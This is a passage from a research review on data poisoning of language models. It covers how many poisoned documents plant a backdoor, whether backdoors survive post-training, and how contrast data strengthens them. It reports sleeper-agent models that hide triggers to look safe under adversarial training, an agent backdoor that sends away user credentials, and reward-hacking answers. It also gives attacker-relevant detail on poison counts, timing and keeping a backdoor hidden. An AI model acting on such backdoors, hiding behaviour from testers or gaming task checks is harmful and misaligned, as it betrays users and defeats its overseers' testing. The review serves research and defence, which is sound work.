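Some of the inserted biographies included a person's university, email address and a long random identifier. After training on 16 copies of a biography in the smaller corpus, the 8-billion-parameter model could supply a missing detail with close to 100% accuracy if the prompt contained the rest of the biography. Accuracy was much lower when the prompt contained only the person's name. The models could reproduce the random identifier after the full biography, but never from the name alone.

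Wei and colleagues got an even sharper result with WinoGrande, a set of test questions that ask which of two people or things a sentence refers to. They inserted some of the questions into the training data as completed sentences and others as multiple-choice questions with answers. When tested on these questions in the other format, the models did worse than on questions they had never seen. In a separate experiment, they trained models on reworded exam questions with the correct answers, and the models did no better than guessing on the original questions.

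The chat logs come closest to testing whether a model can act on what it has learned. Each log showed someone talking in line with a short personal description, such as being a dancer who hates country music, that was not in the training data. The models did hardly better than chance at picking the description that matched a username from ten options. When they had to match a username to a description instead, their best result was 34% after 64 copies, where chance is 10%. The models had memorised the conversations but could make only limited use of what these implied about the speakers.

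These models are small by current standards and had no post-training. Larger models may use rare text better, but the much stronger models that Calderon and colleagues tested still struggled with reversed questions unless they could pick the answer from a list.

### What makes a rare item easier or harder to learn

Surprising items produce larger gradients, which may be why Chang and colleagues found that the first exposure to a passage had the largest effect. But a surprising answer also starts from a lower probability. If each exposure doubles that probability and none of the gain fades between exposures, an answer that starts at 1% needs six exposures to pass 50%, while one that starts at 0.001% needs 16.

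A model can partly learn a text before first seeing it if the text resembles much of the training data. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, training on scientific papers raised the log probability of unseen papers from the same source by 0.042 per token. Inserting a paper into the training data once added another 0.023. Familiarity may help little with memorising exact wording, since the Hubble models memorised passages from popular books only slightly better than passages from unpopular ones, and only at the larger model size.

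Varied wording helps a model recall a fact in new contexts. When Wei and colleagues trained on a different paraphrase of a biography each time instead of identical copies, the larger model got better at choosing a person's details from the name alone, provided there were many paraphrases. Its accuracy at filling in a single missing detail of the original text fell from 100% to 89%. Chang and colleagues found that identical copies produced larger gains at each exposure, but these gains faded faster, so identical copies and paraphrases ended at a similar level.

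Whether a model retains a fact can depend more on what it learns afterwards than on how it learned the fact. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) taught models a fact, followed by ten others. The models could still use the first fact 8–9% of the time if the later facts came as repeated statements, and 44–48% of the time if they came in varied forms. How the models had learned the first fact made little difference. Some models that could no longer answer questions about a fact still gave the original statement a raised probability, so the training had left a trace that ordinary questions did not reveal.

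A language model can learn a new answer to a question and still accept the old one. Davidson and colleagues taught eight models invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease, then continued training with a different answer and no indication that the old one was wrong. The models switched to producing the new answer, but when asked whether each answer was correct, they accepted both.

The timing of an exposure also matters because of the learning rate, which developers usually lower towards the end of training. *Octen-WebGR* (2026), which trained models to find web pages from memory, found that the sum of the learning rates of all later steps predicted forgetting better than the number of steps did. Models retained an item best if they saw it late, but while the learning rate was still high enough to learn it. They gained almost nothing from exposures near the end, when the rate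 was a fifth of its peak or less.

Batch size changes the number of updates between exposures. When Chang and colleagues made the batches 16 times smaller, they estimated that the model would completely forget exact wording after about 1/37 as many tokens. Most of this difference arises because the model makes 16 times as many updates while reading the same amount of text. Training with very large batches may therefore preserve more rare facts than the corpus size alone would suggest.

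Evenly spaced repetition is not always the best use of a fixed number of exposures. *When to Review* (2026) compared reviewing old examples at random with reviewing them on a schedule during further training, using the same share of training for review in both cases. On Wikipedia facts, TinyLlama, a small model, kept 23.8 percentage points more accuracy on old knowledge with scheduled review.

Without review, models lose rare facts especially easily. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) trained existing models further on updated facts and found that gains for rarely mentioned places and people were small and short-lived. In one run of 100 passes through the same documents, the loss fell steadily, but the model's recall of the facts peaked after three to five passes and then fell sharply.

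## How many poisoned documents it takes to plant a backdoor

In the Hubble experiments, models memorised a passage less well when the same number of copies was spread through a larger corpus. Souly and colleagues found that corpus size made almost no difference when they planted a backdoor during pretraining. The attack worked with 250 poisoned documents at every model size they tried, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

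### The pretraining experiments

The backdoor was meant to make a model produce random text after the trigger and write normally otherwise, which researchers can measure at any point in pretraining. A backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests is harder to study, because a model tends to comply anyway until post-training teaches it to refuse.

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, each on a compute-optimal corpus. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount of text, which makes eight combinations of model and corpus. For each combination they inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions, and they repeated every run with three random seeds:

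8 combinations × 3 poison counts × 3 seeds = 72 models

The researchers tested the attack by having each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, then comparing the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 50 means that the text is, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely tokens. When the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the text was noticeably broken. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size. With 100 documents, the attack failed at every size.

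The way the backdoor developed during training supports the same conclusion. Halfway through training, a large model and a small one have processed the same number of poisoned documents, but the large model has processed far more clean text. Yet the backdoor appeared at similar stages of training in models of different sizes. With 500 poisoned documents, the results for different sizes overlapped throughout training.

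In the main runs, model size and corpus size increased together. In the runs with half and double the data, the model stayed the same while the amount of clean text varied fourfold, and a given number of poisoned documents was still about equally effective. But the main runs covered a much wider, 20-fold range of data. Across that range, larger models may have learned more from each poisoned document, which would have made up for some of the dilution.

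### Poison spread out and poison packed together

In a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues tested a backdoor that makes the model switch from English to German after the trigger. To save computation, they took a half-trained version of Pythia, an open language model with 6.9 billion parameters, and continued its pretraining on text that was 0.1% to 5% poisoned. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had processed, even though runs with a lower share of poison had processed more clean text by the time they reached the same number.

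They also resumed Pythia's training from three points, after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches, using batches made up entirely of poisoned data. All three versions reached a high success rate after four such batches, although the last had already had four times as much clean training as the first.

Each batch held 1,024 examples, so those four batches contained 4,096 poisoned examples, far more than the 250 documents in the main runs. The behaviours differed, but so did the share of each batch that was poisoned. When Souly and colleagues filled 10%, 25% or 50% of a batch with poison, a higher share meant that more poisoned examples were needed in total to reach the same success rate. Ten batches with 10% poison contain as many poisoned examples as two with 50%, but they give the model ten updates towards the backdoor instead of two.

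Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data to learn a backdoor. Their results fit this idea, since putting more poisoned documents in each batch only slightly reduced the number of training steps needed. Adam's update rule could be the reason, since a batch with five times as much poison does not move the parameters five times as far. They present this as a hypothesis for others to investigate, and their experiments did not separate the effect of the number of updates from that of everything else that changes with the density of poison.

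The distinction between the number of poisoned documents and the number of poisoned updates hardly matters for poison scattered through a web crawl. If training takes 10,000 steps, nearly all of 250 randomly placed documents will fall in different batches, so the two counts are almost the same. The main experiments therefore can't show which one has to stay constant.

When pretraining continued on clean data, the German backdoor weakened roughly logarithmically in one run. Chang and colleagues measured a similar forgetting curve for facts. In other runs, one backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps.

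Training aimed directly at the planted behaviour worked much faster. As a stand-in for safety training, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the poisoned Pythia model on 2,000 German questions with English answers, and the backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero. The figure of 250 documents is therefore for a backdoor that is present when pretraining ends, so we cannot infer from it how many documents a backdoor needs to survive in a finished assistant.

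### The fine-tuning experiments

Fine-tuning takes little enough compute that researchers can vary the amount of clean data much more widely. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion parameters, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present and refuse them otherwise. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed to plant the backdoor.

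They summarised the results with a fitted formula, where n is the size of the dataset and k is the number of poisoned examples:

attack success rate ≈ 0.86 × n^(−0.86^k)

Solving the equation for an 80% success rate gives the numbers of poisoned documents below. The last column shows what the attacker would need if success depended instead on the poisoned share of the training data.

| Size of dataset | Poisoned examples by the formula | If a 3% share were required |
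|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 32 | 300 |
| 100,000 | 34 | 3,000 |

The number of poisoned documents needed does rise, but extremely slowly. Souly and colleagues caution that other formulas could fit the same data, so the table summarizes their results and may not hold for much larger datasets.

The learning rate affected the number of poisoned examples needed far more than the amount of clean data did. In a similar experiment, researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo to answer in German after a trigger. With 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 training examples, the success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. But raising the learning rate 16-fold on the 1,000-example dataset cut the number needed from 90 to 20.

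The order of the data mattered too. Poison concentrated at the start of Llama's fine-tuning was mostly ineffective, because the clean examples that followed removed the backdoor. At the end, about 100 poisoned examples could be enough, but not if the learning rate had been falling towards zero. The attack also took more poisoned examples after 10,000 clean ones than after 1,000. Souly and colleagues could not explain this exception to the otherwise constant number required.

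The choice of clean data also limits what the Llama result means. Souly and colleagues included one refusal of a harmful request for every poisoned example. These refusals are contrast data, meaning clean examples that resemble the poison but lack the trigger and show normal behaviour. A dataset with 50 poisoned examples had 50 refusals, whether it contained 1,000 examples or 100,000. All the additional clean data consisted of harmless instructions, which have little bearing on whether to refuse a harmful request.

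The experiment therefore shows that adding unrelated clean data barely weakens the poison's effect. It does not show what happens when the number of refusals grows along with the rest of the dataset, as it might in a developer's own safety training, or whether the poisoned examples would have worked as well with fewer refusals alongside them.

### Other experiments on the poison count

In *SilentCall*, a later fine-tuning study, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters to act as a software agent and to run a hidden command once the date in its instructions reached a certain year. The command sends away the user's credentials. All of the clean examples were contrast data, meaning conversations of the same kind with an earlier date and no hidden command.

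The 161 runs used between 25 and 3,181 poisoned examples and between 795 and 3,181 clean ones. A backdoor counted as installed if it worked on at least 90% of requests containing the trigger. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed a backdoor, even when poisoned examples made up 49% of the data. Backdoors became common at about 1,000 poisoned examples.

Pallakonda and colleagues conclude that the count matters and the share does not, because grouping their runs by share gave no steady trend. Their own figures are less clear:

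| Poison share | Runs with the backdoor installed |
|---|---|
| 0–15% | 0 of 18 |
| 15–25% | 2 of 29 |
| 25–35% | 22 of 48 |
| 35–45% | 6 of 17 |
| 45–55% | 12 of 25 |
| 55–65% | 17 of 20 |
| 65–100% | 4 of 4 |

The backdoor is installed in a larger percentage of runs as the share of poisoned examples rises, apart from one dip from 46% to 35% that is small enough to be chance. This does not show that the share is the cause, because runs with a higher share also tended to have a larger number of poisoned examples.

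Comparing runs with similar shares of poisoned data is more informative. No run learned the backdoor from 750 poisoned examples at a share of about 49%, but two of four runs learned it from 2,000 at about 46%. The larger dataset also gave the model more training steps, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of poisoned examples. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold, which is too little to test whether a constant number of poisoned examples would still work in a dataset 100 times larger.

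Those four runs also show no sharp threshold. They differed only in their random seed, and their final training losses were within 0.007 of each other, but their attack success rates were 23%, 89%, 99.6% and 99.7%.

The share of poisoned examples clearly affected whether the backdoor stayed hidden. When poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of 36 installed backdoors appeared on at most 2% of requests without the trigger, compared with only 7 of 27 when they did. An attacker who wants a hidden backdoor may therefore need a minimum number of poisoned examples and have to keep their share below a maximum.

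*The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) planted a much simpler behaviour, a single word of agreement, with fewer examples. About 50 poisoned examples were enough in fine-tuning sets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples and in models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters. This agrees with Souly and colleagues' finding that the size of the dataset has little effect. But the result depends on what counts as success, because above about 50 examples GPT-3.5-turbo almost always gave the word of agreement and then stopped without providing anything harmful.

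Planting a backdoor during pretraining that survives post-training can be much harder. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to make an agent run a harmful command. With 2,500 poisoned documents the success rate was only 1.4%, and with 250 the attack did not succeed in any run. When they trained models of three sizes on compute-optimal corpora, each with 50,000 poisoned documents and a rare trigger, the success rates from smallest to largest were 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8%. Each size was trained only once, but the results are evidence against a constant count that applies to every behaviour.

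The next table puts the different requirements side by side.

| Experiment | Planted behaviour | Training data | Poisoned examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, pretraining | Gibberish | 6–260 billion tokens | 100 failed, 250 worked |
| Souly and colleagues, fine-tuning GPT-3.5-turbo | Answering in German | 1,000–100,000 examples | 50–90 for 80% success |
| *The 'Sure' Trap*, fine-tuning | A word of agreement | 1,000–10,000 examples | About 50 |
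| Pallakonda and colleagues, fine-tuning | A hidden command | 795–3,181 clean examples | At least 750, commonly 1,000 or more |
| Hu and colleagues, pretraining, tested after post-training | A harmful command | 100 billion tokens | 2,500 gave 1.4% success |

The experiments used different models, training methods and standards of success, so the complexity of the behaviour is only one possible reason why the number of poisoned documents needed differed. Still, the number measured for one backdoor does not reliably predict the number needed for another.

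### Are larger models easier to poison?

If larger models learn more from each poisoned example, this could offset the larger amount of clean data they train on. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, tested the effect of size by fine-tuning 24 models from eight series, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Every dataset had 5,000 examples, and the poisoned datasets included 25 to 100 poisoned ones. These taught models to give harmful answers, to be biased against a politician, or, in the only backdoor tested, to write insecure code when the prompt mentioned a particular year.

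Larger models learned significantly more of the harmful answers and the political bias. They also tended to learn more of the backdoor, but that trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.13 after five passes through the data). In one series, Google's Gemma 2, larger versions seemed to learn less. Bowen and colleagues suggest this could be because of how Google trained the series, or because the smallest version is unusually vulnerable. Without Gemma 2, the trend after five passes was significant for all three kinds of poison.

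Every dataset had 5,000 examples, so the number and share of poisoned examples always changed together, and the experiment cannot show which one matters. The results do make it plausible that larger models' greater susceptibility to poisoning offsets the dilution of poisoned examples in larger corpora. To explain the trend, Bowen and colleagues suggest that larger models may need fewer examples to learn in general, or that their safety training may be easier to undo, but they leave both explanations for future work.

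### General damage and the poison share

An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything faces a different problem from one who wants a backdoor. Halder and colleagues measured this general damage as the relative increase in perplexity on clean text:

damage = (perplexity of the poisoned model ÷ perplexity of the clean model) − 1

The power law that they found can be written as:

damage ≈ C × shareᵃ

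If C and a stayed the same as corpora grew, 20 times as much clean text would require 20 times as much poison for the same damage. However, Halder and colleagues compared models trained on equal amounts of text, so doubling the poison's share also doubled its count, and their measurements can't separate the two effects. The exponent also changes during training, so the share alone does not determine the damage.

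Their linear model gives a clearer reason for the share to matter. Each training example falls at random on one of P coordinates, and the model's estimate for a coordinate depends only on the examples that fell there. If there are D examples, the average coordinate receives:

- clean examples: (1 − share) × D / P
- poisoned examples: share × D / P

When the model and its data grow together, as in compute-optimal training, D / P stays the same. The mixture at an average coordinate then depends only on the poisoned share of the data, so an attacker who wants to damage the whole model needs more poison as the model grows.

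We can apply this model to backdoors by putting all the poisoned examples on one coordinate, though Halder and colleagues do not do this themselves. The table shows how many poisoned examples it takes to match the clean ones on that coordinate.

| Coordinates | Clean examples | Clean examples per coordinate | Poison needed to match them on one coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 20 million | 20 | 20 |
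| 20 million | 400 million | 20 | 20 |
| 1 million | 400 million | 400 | 400 |

The attacker needs the same number of poisoned examples as before when the model grows along with the data (second row), but 20 times as many when only the data grow (last row). Real features are not equally common, and a larger model does not simply divide its data among more of them, so this example illustrates Souly and colleagues' result but does not derive it. It still shows how an attacker could need a fixed number of poisoned examples to plant a backdoor but a fixed share of the data to cause general damage.

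### Reconciling the constant count with Hubble

The table also suggests that Hubble's results look different partly because model size stayed fixed while the corpus grew fivefold, whereas Souly and colleagues' main runs increased both. Hubble's larger model also needed only about a quarter as many copies of a passage as the model one-eighth its size.

We can combine the two Hubble results in a rough calculation. Suppose, as the worst case for the attacker, that the number of copies needed rises in direct proportion to the corpus. Making the model and corpus both eight times larger then multiplies the requirement by 8 for the extra data and divides it by 4 for the extra parameters:

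8 ÷ 4 = 2

If the same trend continued over the nearly 22-fold range of model sizes in Souly and colleagues' main runs, the number of poisoned documents needed would rise about 2.8-fold. Their tests at 100 and 250 documents could have missed a rise of almost 2.5-fold. If the threshold were just over 100 documents for the smallest model and just under 250 for the largest, every run would still have failed at 100 and succeeded at 250. The similar learning curves suggest that the real rise was smaller, but the two sets of experiments conflict much less than they appear to.

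Researchers have partly tested this explanation. Bowen and colleagues' results support the idea that larger models learn more from the same poison. But Souly and colleagues found little dilution when they trained models of the same size on half or double the data, so growth in model size is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Competition from clean data could also be part of the explanation. A rare trigger hardly ever appears in clean text, so training on that text may leave the trigger's own parameters almost unchanged, as in the single-weight illustration. A passage from a book, by contrast, consists of ordinary words, so clean text keeps training the model on their usual continuations. Souly and colleagues did not test this directly. A direct test would keep the poison fixed and vary how often the trigger appears in clean documents.

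Another difference is that the model must store a particular sequence of words to reproduce a passage, but needs to learn only one rule for the gibberish backdoor. Each poisoned document trains the model on that rule over hundreds of tokens. Neither group planted both a passage and a backdoor in the same model, so the size of this effect is unknown.

The scoring may also hide some dilution. Hubble's loss comparison was already close to 100% for both model sizes after 256 copies, so it could hardly have detected a difference between corpora. Similarly, a backdoor well past the threshold for success will look equally successful in a small and a large corpus. Souly and colleagues' learning curves reduce this concern, but the researchers did not test any counts between 100 and 250, where differences between models would be easiest to see.

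### Larger models and more complex behaviours

Anthropic, which took part in Souly and colleagues' study, limits the finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviour in that experimental setup. The number of poisoned documents needed was near-constant in those experiments, but no established theory implies that it must remain so beyond them. Even the largest model tested was far smaller than the most capable current models and was trained on far less text.

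The results do limit how fast the requirement could have been growing within the range tested. If it rose as a power of the corpus size, a rise of less than 2.5-fold over a nearly 22-fold range means an exponent below about 0.3. The same trend over a further hundredfold increase, to 26 trillion tokens, would raise the requirement by a factor of at most:

100^0.3 ≈ 4

That would be about 1,000 documents for the gibberish backdoor, compared with 25,000 if the attacker had to keep the poisoned share of the data the same. This calculation assumes the model keeps growing in proportion to its data. Developers often train a model on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. That case is closer to Hubble's comparison of one model on two corpora, and the number of documents needed could then rise faster.

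## How clean data weakens, preserves or strengthens a rare signal

The experiments on poison counts mostly varied the amount of clean data. The content of that data matters too, because a clean example can contradict a planted behaviour, have nothing to do with it, or help the model connect the behaviour to its trigger.

Suppose an attacker has planted a backdoor that makes a model answer in German whenever a question contains a code word. The table lists three kinds of clean data that a developer might add.

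| Clean data | Example | Likely effect on the backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated data | Computer code without the code word | Little effect, or slow weakening |
| Contrast data | Similar questions without the code word, answered in English | Ties the behaviour to the code word, and sometimes strengthens it |
| Corrective data | Questions with the code word, answered in English | Weakens it directly |

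### Why unrelated data can leave a backdoor in place

In the single-weight illustration, training on examples without the trigger does not change the trigger's weight. Clean data can weaken poison that has no trigger, however, because that poison changes how the model behaves on ordinary inputs, and clean data trains the model to behave normally on those inputs.

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) tested poison with and without a trigger. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on examples of risky financial advice. This training makes a model misaligned more generally, so it also gives harmful answers on other subjects. After 1,500 such examples without a trigger, 19–25% of the model's answers were misaligned. When they mixed in 30,000 general instructions with normal answers, the rate was 3.4–6.4%, close to the original model's 4.8%.

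In another experiment, an instruction to be malicious preceded each poisoned example and served as a trigger. With the same 30,000 clean examples mixed in, 49–54% of answers were misaligned when the trigger was present, and 3.3–5.4% when it was absent. The instruction's meaning may account for part of the effect, but a made-up tag with no clear link to the behaviour also worked. With 6,000 poisoned examples, 39–44% of answers were misaligned with the tag and at most 3.6% without it.

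The lack of a trigger may also explain why the poison share matters in some attacks. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an attack that makes a model's responses more favorable to a chosen person or idea. According to the post, 2,000 poisoned examples with 3,000 clean ones worked as well as 4,000 with 6,000, so doubling the poison didn't help when its share stayed at 40%.

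### What makes a backdoor fade

Weight decay shrinks a trigger's weight even if the trigger never appears. With the usual version of Adam, each step shrinks a weight by this fraction:

shrinkage per step = learning rate × weight decay

The amount that weight decay shrinks an unused weight can vary greatly between training stages. Hu and colleagues, who planted a harmful command in an agent, used a weight decay of 0.1 in pretraining and lowered the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.00001 over about 122,000 steps. By the formula, a weight that received no gradient after the start of pretraining would keep only about 0.2% of its size. A weight that received none during the last quarter would keep about 83%, because the learning rate was low by then. They then fine-tuned without weight decay, so an unused weight would not shrink at all during that stage.

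In real networks, the trigger's effect usually passes through parameters that also process ordinary text, and training on clean text changes those parameters for reasons unrelated to the trigger. These changes could explain why the trigger's effect gradually weakened when Souly and colleagues continued pretraining on clean data, though they did not identify the cause.

A backdoor can even disappear while the poison is still in the training data. In one experiment, Clarke and colleagues trained all the parameters of Google's Gemma-3-4b-it in nine runs. The model learned the backdoor in every run, but in six runs it lost the backdoor between the 7th and 16th pass through the data and never regained it. In nine other runs on the same data, they trained only a small set of added parameters, and the backdoor was still there after 20 passes. The learning rates also differed, so the number of trained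 parameters may not explain the difference.

Clean data can also suppress the planted behaviour without changing the trigger's weight. For example, a backdoor with a trigger weight of 3.13 might make a model comply with harmful requests. If the rest of the input favours neither complying nor refusing, the model complies 96% of the time when the trigger is present. If safety training then makes the model much more inclined to refuse, so that the rest of the input contributes −6, the total score falls to −2.87 and the model complies only about 5% of the time. The backdoor seems to be gone, but the trigger still adds 3.13 to the score.

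### Backdoors after post-training

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues gave language models backdoors and then tried to remove them with standard safety training. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the backdoors could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that cause bad behaviour and train the model to behave well on them. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers more accurately, so they looked safe in tests but kept the backdoor.

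The experiment shows that safety training can fail to remove an established backdoor, but it doesn't show that an outsider could plant one. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, point out that Hubinger's team added the backdoor after pretraining, using a large amount of malicious data. Zhang's team instead poisoned the pretraining data. They trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then used clean post-training to turn the models into chat assistants.

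| Planted behaviour | Needs a trigger? | Result after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Producing gibberish | Yes | Up to 100% of triggered prompts |
| Repeating private text from the prompt | Yes | Leaked more than a handwritten attack on clean models, except at the smallest size |
| Favouring a chosen product or false fact | No | Consistent bias towards the attacker's choice |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No consistent rise in unsafe answers |

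The gibberish backdoor still had a clear effect when only 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned, which is about a million tokens.

Safety training directly targets compliance with harmful requests, whereas ordinary post-training does little to address gibberish after a trigger. This could explain why compliance was the only behaviour that failed to persist. Zhang and colleagues suggest another possibility, that their models were too weak to write coherent answers to harmful requests. The trigger still often made these models' output break down, so post-training had not erased everything they had learned from the poison.

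If post-training only suppresses a behaviour, later training might bring it back. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested this for general misalignment, but not for backdoors. After more fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions and Python code, models were generally about as misaligned as they were right after post-training.

Hu and colleagues tested backdoors in the longer training process that produces an agent. They poisoned 0.1% of 100 billion pretraining tokens, then post-trained the model on clean data in three stages: fine-tuning on example conversations, training on preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. One trigger was ordinary text that could occur in a user's request, and the other was a rare string that an attacker would have to insert into something the agent reads.

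The next table shows how often the finished agents produced the harmful command after training on the more effective of two types of poison. The researchers made 32 attempts at each of about 1,000 requests and averaged the results over three training runs.

| Parameters | Ordinary text: at least 1 of 32 attempts | Ordinary text: single attempt | Rare string: at least 1 of 32 attempts | Rare string: single attempt |
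|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The two measures answer different questions. An attacker with one chance to reach one user should look at the single-attempt rate, while an attacker whose trigger comes up many times needs only one success. The attempts were also far from independent. If every attempt on the 1.7-billion-parameter model had a 10.9% chance of success, at least one of 32 would succeed about 97% of the time:

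1 − (1 − 0.109)³² ≈ 0.97

The measured figure is 51.9%. Differences between training runs explain part of the gap, and the rest suggests that some requests set off the backdoor repeatedly while others never did.

Success rose with model size for both triggers. Models of all three sizes trained on the same amount of text, so the poison was no more diluted for the larger ones. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through post-training. However, results varied widely between runs. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model and the ordinary-text trigger, the rate of at least one success in 32 attempts ranged from 24% to 84%.

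The comparison between the triggers is less clear, because some of the difference may come from the requests instead of the triggers. Hu and colleagues tested the ordinary-text trigger in requests to set up software, where downloading and running a script is a plausible step. They tested the rare-string trigger in unrelated tasks, such as searching files, and excluded requests to download or install anything.

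Post-training made the backdoor easier to observe. With the ordinary-text trigger, the share of requests on which the largest model produced the command at least once in 32 attempts rose from 30% after pretraining to 92% after fine-tuning. The two later stages changed this share very little. Hu and colleagues attribute the rise to the model learning the conversation format used in the test, which it needed before it could act on the backdoor it had already learned.

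Success fell sharply at lower poison shares. With the rare string and the largest model, reducing the poison from 0.1% to 0.01% cut the rate of success in at least one of 32 attempts from 20.0% to 0.8%. At 0.0005%, the rate was 1.4%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the rise from 0.8% to 1.4% is probably chance. The 92.7% result required about 500,000 poisoned documents, 2,000 times as many as the gibberish backdoor required in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

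Performance on clean inputs did not reveal the poisoning. The largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. After post-training, the poisoned models never produced the harmful command on ordinary command-line tasks.

### How contrast data can strengthen poison

Clarke and colleagues' main finding is that some poison does little on its own but plants a backdoor once the training set also includes contrast data. In their simplest example, they took a network that already recognised all ten MNIST digits and fine-tuned it on 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4, each with a small white patch and the label "7". They also included correctly labelled pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch. When they added the patch to test pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the network classified 9.8% of them as 7s.

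The researchers then repeated the fine-tuning with 9,000 extra pictures of the digits 0 to 4, correctly labelled and without the patch. The figure rose to 60.5%. When the extra pictures showed 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead, it fell to 6.2%, so the amount of data did not cause the rise.

The network learned the poison with or without the extra clean pictures, and nearly always classified patched digits from 0 to 4 as 7s. But the clean pictures changed how far the effect spread. The 500 poisoned pictures are consistent with two rules, that the patch means 7 or that the digits 0 to 4 are 7s, and the clean pictures of 0 to 4 contradict the second.

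#### A model with two features

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a regression model that has two features, the task and the trigger. The task feature stands for what poisoned examples have in common with contrast data, such as the type of request and the format of the answer. Poisoned examples contain both features and show the planted behaviour, which has a target value of 1. Contrast examples contain only the task feature and show normal behaviour, which has a target value of 0.

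Let T be the part of the behaviour that the model attributes to the task, and G the part that it attributes to the trigger. With k poisoned and m contrast examples, and leaving out random noise, training minimises:

k × (1 − T − G)² + m × T² + a × T² + b × G²

The first two terms are the errors on the poisoned and contrast examples. The last two are penalties that keep the model close to its original state. Clarke and colleagues assume that a is much smaller than b, because a network represents a whole type of task more strongly than a detail such as a name. A small change to its weights is then enough to attach the behaviour to the task. The solution for the trigger is:

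G = 1 / (1 + b/k + b/(a + m))

The table uses their illustrative values, a = 50 and b = 1,500, with 5,000 poisoned examples.

| Contrast examples | Attributed to the task (T) | Attributed to the trigger (G) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| 5,000 | 0.19 | 0.63 |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.76 |

With poison alone, the model learns to link the behaviour almost entirely to the task, because the penalty is lower than for linking it to the trigger. A tester who asks ordinary questions containing the trigger will see almost no effect, since those questions do not involve the task. Contrast examples show the task thousands of times without the behaviour, so the task no longer reliably predicts it and the model has to rely on the trigger.

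If the clean data only partly resembles the poison, m becomes q × m, where q runs from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for a perfect match. Any amount of unrelated data therefore leaves G at 0.03. The number of poisoned examples also limits G. With 500 of them, G cannot exceed 0.25, even with unlimited contrast data.

#### Results in language models

The same pattern appeared in three experiments with Qwen3-8B. All the figures below are for prompts that contain the trigger.

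| Planted behaviour | Poison alone | With contrast data |
|---|---|---|
| Answering in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Writing like someone from the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Giving misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |

The poison in the German experiment was 5,000 lists of numbers, with no German in them. A copy of the model with instructions to answer in German wrote the lists in response to prompts that mentioned a particular first name. The experiment relies on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output has no visible connection to the trait. The contrast data was 100,000 similar lists that the original model wrote for prompts with other names or none. Training on only the poisoned lists produced no German answers, even when it ran for as many steps as training on the full mixture.

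In the 19th-century experiment, which did not involve a second model, the poison was 600 answers giving bird names from an old book that are no longer in use. The contrast data was 20,000 answers giving names from the same book that are still in use. A language model judged which answers sounded like the 19th century, and the researchers found it lenient, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

In the misalignment experiment, the poisoned examples were answers that exploited the way a task was marked. Each was paired with an instruction to care only about passing. Developers use these instructions, called inoculation prompts, to make a model associate bad behaviour with the instruction and behave well without it. The contrast data was the original model's own answers to similar tasks, paired with an ordinary instruction.

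Under the inoculation prompt, 4.3% of the model's answers were misaligned before training and 6.7% after training on poison alone. After training on a mixture that was 20% poison, 15.7% were misaligned under the inoculation prompt and 4.5% under the ordinary one. Every training set had 970 examples, so the mixture had a stronger effect with about 194 poisoned examples than the pure poison had with 970. Each run's rate comes from the point in training where misalignment under the inoculation prompt was highest, which may make all the trained models look somewhat worse than they were.

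Measurements inside the German models support the regression explanation. Clarke and colleagues measured how far training had moved a model's internal state in the direction associated with answering in German. After training on 100,000 poisoned lists alone, the shift was 100 units for prompts with the trigger name and 51 for other prompts. After training on 5,000 of those lists with contrast data, it was 600 units for prompts with the name, while the shift for other prompts was mostly in a different direction. The poisoned lists alone had therefore moved the model slightly toward German on all kinds of prompts, but not enough to change its answers.

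#### When the effect appears and when it fails

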